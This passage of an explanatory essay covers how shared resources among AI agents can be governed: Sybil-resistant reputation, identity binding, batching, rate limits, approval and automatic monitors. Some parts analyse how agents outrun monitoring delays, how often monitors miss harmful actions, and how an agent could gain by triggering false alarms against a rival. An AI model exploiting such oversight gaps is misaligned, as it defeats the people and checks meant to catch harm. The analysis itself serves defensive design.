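R changes over time, and a new agent has nothing to leave behind. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) similarly compares what an agent could take from those who trust it now with its existing reputation and the cost of building a new identity. This suggests limiting what newcomers can take. If a newcomer can gain at most $1 from a breach, an entry cost of $5 is enough to deter it. The limits should then rise no faster than R, or an agent could build a good record just to exploit it once.

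Fees also keep out honest agents. Under strict rotation, C's owner gets an average of $2.67 a night, so recovering a $50 fee would take 19 nights. Someone who needs the GPU for only a week would stay away. A refundable deposit is less of an obstacle.

### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, shows what happens when names and ratings are both cheap. It launched on the blockchain Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each agent gets an identity that its owner can sell, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May:

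| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

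Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by using a second wallet. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and ratings can be almost any size. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 wouldn't be enough, because one more top rating would still lift the average to 90 for the median agent on each blockchain.

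The study flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. This suggests shared control but doesn't prove it, since an employer might fund wallets for many people. The ratings support the suspicion, because the largest groups went through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels. Not all of these ratings were self-promotion, however. Among agents that also had other ratings, those from flagged reviewers raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

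Little money depends on these ratings so far. The researchers could trace $0.70 in payments to the median agent on Base, though even this was 259 times the cost of a rating. The number of registrations is also a poor measure of how many agents are in use. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, but this figure doesn't show how many people are behind the accounts.

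At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence, replacing the average with a median or similar measure, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet. Proof of payment wouldn't be enough by itself, because an owner could buy from its own agent and get the money back.

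*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rating a seller from each buyer's viewpoint. The rating depends on chains of payments that connect the seller to parties the buyer already trusts. Fake customers who trade only with one another add nothing to it, because no such chain reaches them. The researchers simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, using records of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method that relies on similar buyers' choices. But an honest newcomer has no chain of payments either, so it is again at a disadvantage.

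### Can a language model have a reputation?

Better ratings may not be enough if the agent behind them keeps changing. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation can't govern agents built on language models at all. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Reputation works only for someone who persists, behaves fairly consistently, suffers from a bad record and can't cheaply start again. Hu and colleagues list eight such preconditions and trace them all to having a body.
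2. An agent has no fixed boundary. Its owner can replace the model, prompt or tools while the name and rating stay the same.
3. Its character isn't stable. A new prompt can give the same model a different persona, and personas also drift during long conversations.
4. Punishment doesn't teach it anything lasting. Its model doesn't change during use, and its owner can erase its memory.
5. Copies cost almost nothing, so an owner can replace a discredited agent with an identical one.
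6. A good rating therefore doesn't show what an agent will do next, and a bad one doesn't improve it.

The second and third premises show that a rating can mislead, but not how often it does. An owner that earns money from a good rating has a reason to keep the service reliable, whatever model it uses. Hu and colleagues mention RepuNet, a reputation system that worked among language-model agents with persistent identities and stable configurations, and take it as confirmation that reputation works when its preconditions hold. If so, the obvious remedy is to create those conditions where possible. *AgentReputation* (2026), for example, proposes ratings that depend on the kind of task and on how the work was verified, though it leaves open how newcomers would get started.

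The fourth premise matters less than it seems, because a sanction can work without changing the model. In the Cournot market, fines and notices reduced collusion while the models stayed the same. The owner can also respond by changing the prompt or buying a better model.

The strongest reply is that sanctions can bind the principal. If A's owner loses turns or money because of A's bad record, it doesn't matter whether A can suffer. Hu and colleagues say much the same about companies. A company has no body, but it does have a reputation, and the people behind it bear the losses.

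They accept that this works for agents with an identifiable operator, but expect it to fail as chains of delegation get longer and people take the blame for agents they barely control. It fails completely when there is no principal, as with abandoned agents that are still running or agents that pay their bills from their own wallets.

This objection is weaker for shared resources than for the web as a whole. The GPU's operator can require every job to have either an owner who accepts liability or a deposit behind it. If A's owner hires a contractor whose agent hires another agent, the operator can still hold A's owner responsible, leaving A's owner to recover the money from the contractor. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make false names unprofitable, but regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

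Their argument is more convincing about prediction. A fine gives A's owner a reason to be careful, but B can't tell from A's record under an old model whether the new one will finish by 6 a.m. Hu and colleagues would therefore tie each rating to a configuration and reset it whenever the model, prompt, tools or memory changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) takes a related approach, combining fingerprints of an agent's model and behavior with a cryptographic identity and a rule on who is liable. It is hard to decide how much change should trigger a reset. An agent's memory may change every time it runs, so resetting its rating after every change could keep it from ever building a record.

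### Linking agents to owners without exposing them

Owners can be sanctioned for what their agents do only if someone knows who they are. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define identity binding as verifying a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate. The identity doesn't have to be public. The system could reveal it only to authorised parties, for example for a lawsuit, or show only that a real person is responsible.

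That last option protects privacy well but doesn't stop Sybil identities, since the same real person could be behind ten agents. Reid and colleagues want other agents to be able to see when several agents belong to one principal. A fair rotation needs this information but not the owner's name.

Friedman and Resnick proposed that an authority give each person a single identifier for each setting, such as one shared machine, with encryption keeping the identifier separate from the person's real name. A cheater couldn't return to the same machine under a new name, but nobody could connect their activities there with those elsewhere.

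*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that proofs of being a unique person don't carry over to AI agents, which have no bodies and are easy to copy. The objection doesn't apply if the credential belongs to the agent's owner. A person could then run any number of agents, and they would all share that person's turns. Companies are harder to handle, because a firm could use the credentials of a hundred employees, and the credentials wouldn't determine whether it should get one turn or a hundred.

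| Remedy | Cost to an honest owner | What others learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | An identity check | Anything from the owner's name to only that one exists | An owner can hide behind several companies |
| Deposit | Money locked up for each name | Nothing about the owner | Names that break no other rule get their deposits back |
| One credential per person | One identity check | Which agents on this machine share an owner | People can lend or sell their credentials |

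A deposit makes whitewashing expensive but hardly deters an owner that wants extra turns. If F registers ten names and each follows the schedule, F gets all ten deposits back. The owners would need a rule that names found to be under shared control forfeit their deposits, or a per-name fee higher than the value of the extra turns.

Identity binding and credentials both need an issuer that the owners trust, and agents on different services must be able to read what it issues. Common standards would help agents do this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. A standard could let the GPU's operator read a credential issued elsewhere, but the operator would still have to decide which issuers to accept.

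## Agents that act faster than they are monitored

Even if the GPU's operator knows who owns every agent, an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. The monitoring delay is the time between an agent's action and the moment a monitor, which may be a person or a program, can respond to it. If an agent keeps repeating a harmful action at a steady rate, its exposure, meaning the harm it can do in that time, is

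actions per second × delay in seconds × harm per action.

If monitoring lags by one minute, an agent that makes 30 requests a second makes 30 × 60 = 1,800 requests before anyone can respond. Together they waste $1.80 if each request wastes a tenth of a cent, but they delete 1,800 files if each request deletes one.

The formula overstates harm that has a limit. For example, an agent can empty a shared budget only once. Exposures add up across a group of agents, and copies of one model often make the same mistake at the same time. Thirty copies doing so would make 54,000 requests in that minute. Anthropic warns that isolated problems can quickly become systemic failures in this way.

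Responding to a violation takes several steps, and speeding up a short one saves little time. Suppose A keeps overwriting B's files. A program scans the log once a minute, the operator takes ten minutes to decide whether A is breaking a rule, and restoring the files takes two hours. A can then carry on for up to 11 minutes. Scanning every second would reduce this only to about ten. If the owners had agreed beforehand to suspend any agent that overwrites another owner's files, A could carry on for at most a minute, even with the slower scan. Neither change would shorten the two hours needed to restore B's files.

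### When the fastest agent wins

In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, programs that polled the queue 30 times a second got about one job accepted for every 20,500 requests. Such programs also make monitoring harder, because an agent decides only once to start one. A monitor that checks only the agent's own decisions therefore records one action while the queue receives 1,800 requests a minute.

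Under first come, first served, an agent can gain priority by asking more often. Suppose a GPU slot becomes free at a random moment, and agent A asks for it 30 times a second while agent B asks once a minute. B gets it about once in 3,600 times. If B also starts asking 30 times a second, each agent wins half the time, but the system now has to answer 3,600 requests a minute. Either agent could then double its rate and win three times out of four. As long as sending requests takes almost no effort, each agent has a reason to keep speeding up, and the requests use up bandwidth that both need.

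If a queue records each agent's place, agents have no reason to keep asking, because a second request doesn't move them forward. They can still race to join the queue.

### Claims that go out of date

A fast agent can also overtake one that has already checked the resource. Suppose agent A sees at 10:00:00 p.m. that slot 1 is free, spends eight seconds working out its next step and then starts its job. If agent B starts a job there at 10:00:03, the slot was free when A checked it but is taken when A acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, an old problem in operating systems. Fencing tokens protect against one form of it.

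Language models lengthen the gap between checking and acting because they reason in between. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. They judged that 56 left room for the fault because a later step assumed that something read in an earlier step had not changed. They then combined pairs of steps into single operations, so the model no longer had to interpret the first result before taking the second step. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

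If other agents change the resource at random, once a minute on average, a claim goes out of date within 1.70 seconds about 2.8% of the time, and within 0.07 seconds about 0.1% of the time. The risk is higher when agents compete for the resource, because their changes aren't random. When a slot becomes free, every waiting agent may try to claim it in the same second.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Each page changed while the agent was deciding what to do. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Some coped with a new layout because they selected buttons by name instead of by position, but selecting by name didn't help when a price changed or a time limit ran out.

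Jiang and colleagues' remedy records changes to the page while the agent is planning and checks the record just before the agent acts. If something relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. But a page that updates constantly could keep the agent from ever acting, just as frequent edits to auth.py could starve Bob's agent under MPAC.

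A complete fix has to combine the check and the action in a single request, such as "start this job in slot 1 if the slot is free". The GPU's operator could easily offer this, but websites have no standard equivalent, because an agent can't freeze a page while it thinks. There is still little research on the fault. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only these two papers on it.

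### The flash crash

Anthropic points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. Financial markets offer the best-documented case in which it wasn't. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official findings by staff of the two US market regulators at length:

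| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The E-Mini has fallen 5.1%, and buy orders are below 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices stabilise and soon begin to rise |
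| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 other securities, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is almost back where it started |

The selling program followed its instructions, which were to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Such a rule sells eight times as fast when volume is eight times as high, even if volume is high because everyone is trying to sell.

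Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These firms bought or sold the last contracts at the best price just before slower traders could, which pushed the price further in the direction it was already moving.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders (CME Group, 2010). It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't know whether prices would have turned around without it. But the timing fits, and Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short automatic pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. The pause could start so quickly because the exchange had set the trigger in advance. CME still uses a similar rule, which temporarily stops trading in a contract if its price moves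 too far within a set time (CME Group, *Velocity Logic*). According to Interactive Brokers, this rule was triggered several times on 9 April 2025, after a tariff announcement.

A pause in one place may just move the activity elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in three falling stocks that afternoon, but according to CME Group, orders moved to other venues and the prices kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Likewise, an operator that pauses agents on one GPU may send them all to the next one.

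### Removing the prize for being first

Pausing trading stops the race for speed only until trading resumes. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges should instead stop rewarding tiny differences in speed.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news raises a share's value, a firm that has offered to sell at the old price tries to cancel its offer, while other firms try to buy before it can. If ten equally fast firms are racing, including the seller, the seller is first only one time in ten. Firms that post offers protect themselves by setting worse prices for everyone, so ordinary investors pay for the race. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, gives the example of a $300 million cable laid in 2010, which cut a message's round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable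 soon became obsolete, and firms now compete over microseconds and even nanoseconds.

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and carries out all the trades at a single price. Within a batch, firms have to compete on price because arriving earlier gains them nothing.

The same method works for resource claims. Suppose A's claim on a GPU slot arrives one millisecond before B's. Under first come, first served, A always wins. If the operator instead collects claims in 100-millisecond batches and draws lots within each batch, A's lead helps only if a batch ends during that millisecond, which happens 1 time in 100. A's chance of winning is therefore 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 100% = 50.5%. If the slot is worth $10 to A, arriving a millisecond before B rather than at the same time is worth $5 under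 first come, first served, but only five cents with batches.

The batch has to be long compared with the differences in speed that it should cancel out. Language-model agents may differ by seconds:

| Rule | A's chance if B is 1 millisecond later | A's chance if B is 5 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 100% | 100% |
| Lottery every 0.1 seconds | 50.5% | 100% |
| Lottery every minute | 50.0% | 54.2% |

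If several agents want the slot, the lottery must also count only one claim per owner. Otherwise, an agent that sends 30 requests a second gets 30 tickets a second, and faster agents are again more likely to win. An auction doesn't have this problem, because repeating a bid doesn't raise it.

Batching delays claims by half an interval on average. Speed may also have benefits that batching doesn't replace. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2021), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, found that batch auctions reduce fast traders' profits from their information, but that faster trading can increase competition and improve prices within the auctions. According to Budish, continuous trading was still the most widely used design in 2023.

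Agents' resource claims differ from market trades in several ways. New buyers could arrive during the five-second pause, but pausing a GPU queue doesn't create more GPUs, and the claims that build up may all arrive at once when the queue reopens. An exchange can also watch the price for signs of trouble, while no single number shows that two agents are ruining each other's code. And exchanges can cancel many bad trades afterwards, but an agent's operator can't take back an email or recover the hours a GPU spent on the wrong job. Batching is easier to apply to agents than pauses are, because it requires only that someone collects the claims and that a short wait does little harm.

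### Slowing agents down

Batches settle which agent goes first but don't limit how often agents act. The simplest way to limit that is to cap each agent's request rate. At one request a second instead of 30, an agent can act 60 times during a one-minute delay instead of 1,800. But a fixed limit is too strict when the system is idle and may be too loose when it is busy, and an owner can evade it by using many names. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance to online services, with higher limits than people get so that agents have a reason to use it. In an emergency, the operator could close that entrance without shutting people out.

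Additive-increase multiplicative-decrease control, long used to manage congestion on the internet, adjusts the limit automatically. Each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount until it detects any sign of overload, then cuts it by a fixed proportion, often half. Suppose a service can handle 60 requests a second, and agent A sends 50 while agent B sends 10. At the first overload, they drop to 25 and 5. They then rise by equal amounts until they reach capacity at 40 and 20, drop to 20 and 10, and reach capacity again at 35 and 25. Each cut halves the difference between them, so they approach equal shares without exchanging messages. However, an agent that refuses to cut its rate can take the capacity the others give up, so competing agents need someone to enforce the rule.

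Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, put such a rule in a proxy, a program that sits between agents and the provider of their language model. In April, they had started 11 coding agents on one account, and three died from connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. They believe that all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart. Their proxy, HiveMind, works as follows:

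1. It limits how many requests can be open at once and holds the rest, with urgent tasks first.
2. It tracks the provider's own limits and slows down before reaching them.
3. It raises the number of open requests by 0.5 at a time while replies are fast, and halves it after an error or when replies become slow.
4. If at least half of a series of 20 requests fail, it stops everything for ten seconds and then sends one request as a test.
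5. It warns an agent that has used 85% of its token budget. At 100%, it saves the agent's state and stops it.
6. It repeats failed requests itself, after random and increasingly long waits, so the agent notices only a slower reply.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind in seven scenarios with a simulated provider. With five agents, nothing failed with or without it. In the other six scenarios, with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of the agents died without HiveMind and 0% to 18% died with it. Repeating failed requests mattered most. In a version of the 11-agent scenario, no agents died with the full system, seven died when it didn't repeat requests, and nine died when it only limited the number of open requests. If the agents repeated their own requests, they might all try again at the same moment and cause another overload.

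The comparison somewhat overstates HiveMind's benefit, because the simulated agents stopped at the first error that reached them. With the full system, 18% of the agents failed in the main test of the 11-agent scenario, but none failed in the later one. On two real servers running small local models, all the agents finished with or without HiveMind, so that test showed only that the proxy adds less than three milliseconds of delay per request. Work takes longer overall when HiveMind holds requests back, but more agents finish it. The tests also involved a single machine. Agents with different owners could bypass a proxy like this unless the provider ran it.

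### Approving actions and undoing them

Limits on speed reduce the number of harmful actions but don't distinguish them from useful ones. The other remedies try to, either before the action or afterwards:

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps actions per second | Slows urgent and honest work too | One owner can use many names |
| Additive increase, multiplicative decrease | Raises the rate slowly and cuts it sharply under overload | Leaves capacity unused after each cut | Agents gain by refusing to cut back |
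| Batching | Treats claims in the same interval as simultaneous | A short wait for everyone | Doesn't limit what the winner does |
| Approval | Holds irreversible actions until someone agrees | Reviewers' time | Tired reviewers approve too much |
| Automatic monitor | Detects suspicious actions and may block them | Computing costs and false alarms | Misses some harmful actions |
| Rollback | Undoes harmful actions afterwards | Lost work and uncertainty for others | Some harm is permanent |

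Approval reduces the exposure to zero for the actions it covers, if reviewers make no mistakes. MPAC's pre-commit model requires approval for every change, but where people do the reviewing, it makes sense to reserve it for actions that nobody can undo. Even 200 such actions a day, at two minutes each, would take almost seven hours to review. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complex, and tend to trust automated systems without checking enough. An approval can also go out of date. If an owner approves a purchase at $500 and the price rises to $700 before the agent buys, the approval has created a new gap between check and use. An approval should therefore include its conditions, such as a maximum price, and the seller should check them at the moment of sale.

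Rollback lets agents act at full speed, but somebody has to bear the losses when their actions are undone. Chan and colleagues point out that a merchant can't predict demand well if customers' agents keep reversing their orders. Owners may also watch their agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to undo, so Chan and colleagues suggest making owners pay part of the cost, as with an insurance deductible. The rules for rollback need to be clear beforehand. After the flash crash, Nasdaq cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the market price, so someone who had sold at 59% below it still took the loss. CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or adjusting such trades.

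### Would faster monitors close the gap?

An automatic monitor can respond in a fraction of a second. When harm is easy to recognise, agents can act at any speed if their monitors are fast enough. For example, a simple counter can detect an agent that sends 30 requests a second, and a program can block it at once. But a fast response is less useful when a monitor often misses harmful actions.

Lilienthal and Hong's automatic monitor, which looked for sequences of steps with a gap between check and use, caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. When the monitor was combined with rewritten prompts and fused steps, the share of runs with the fault fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is about eight runs falling to five, which could easily be chance. The monitor used GPT-4o, now an old model, and judged steps only by the descriptions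 of the agent's tools. Newer monitors may do much better.

Suppose an agent makes 30 requests a second. When a monitor detects a problem, it stops the agent within a tenth of a second, after three requests. When the monitor misses the problem, a person stops the agent after a minute, or 1,800 requests. If the monitor catches 25% of cases, the agent makes an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1,800 ≈ 1,351 requests before it is stopped, only a quarter fewer than without the monitor. If the monitor catches 90%, the average is 183. Making it ten times faster would then save fewer than three requests on average, while raising its detection rate from 90% to 95% would save about 90.

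False alarms can be as big a problem. If agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine are real. A person who spends five minutes on each alarm needs about nine hours to check them all. If the monitor blocks flagged actions automatically, it stops about 100 legitimate ones a day. Chan and colleagues note that more capable monitors cost more to run, so companies may choose cheaper ones that make more mistakes.

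A compromise is to let the monitor pause an agent at once and leave the final decision to a person, but this works well only if the pause does little harm. A five-second pause did little harm to the futures market. But if a monitor pauses A's job at 2 a.m. and A's owner wakes up at 7, the GPU sits idle for five hours. The owners could agree that the slot passes to the next agent in line if nobody answers within ten minutes. However, A could then lose its turn because of a false alarm, which gives the next agent a reason to cause one.
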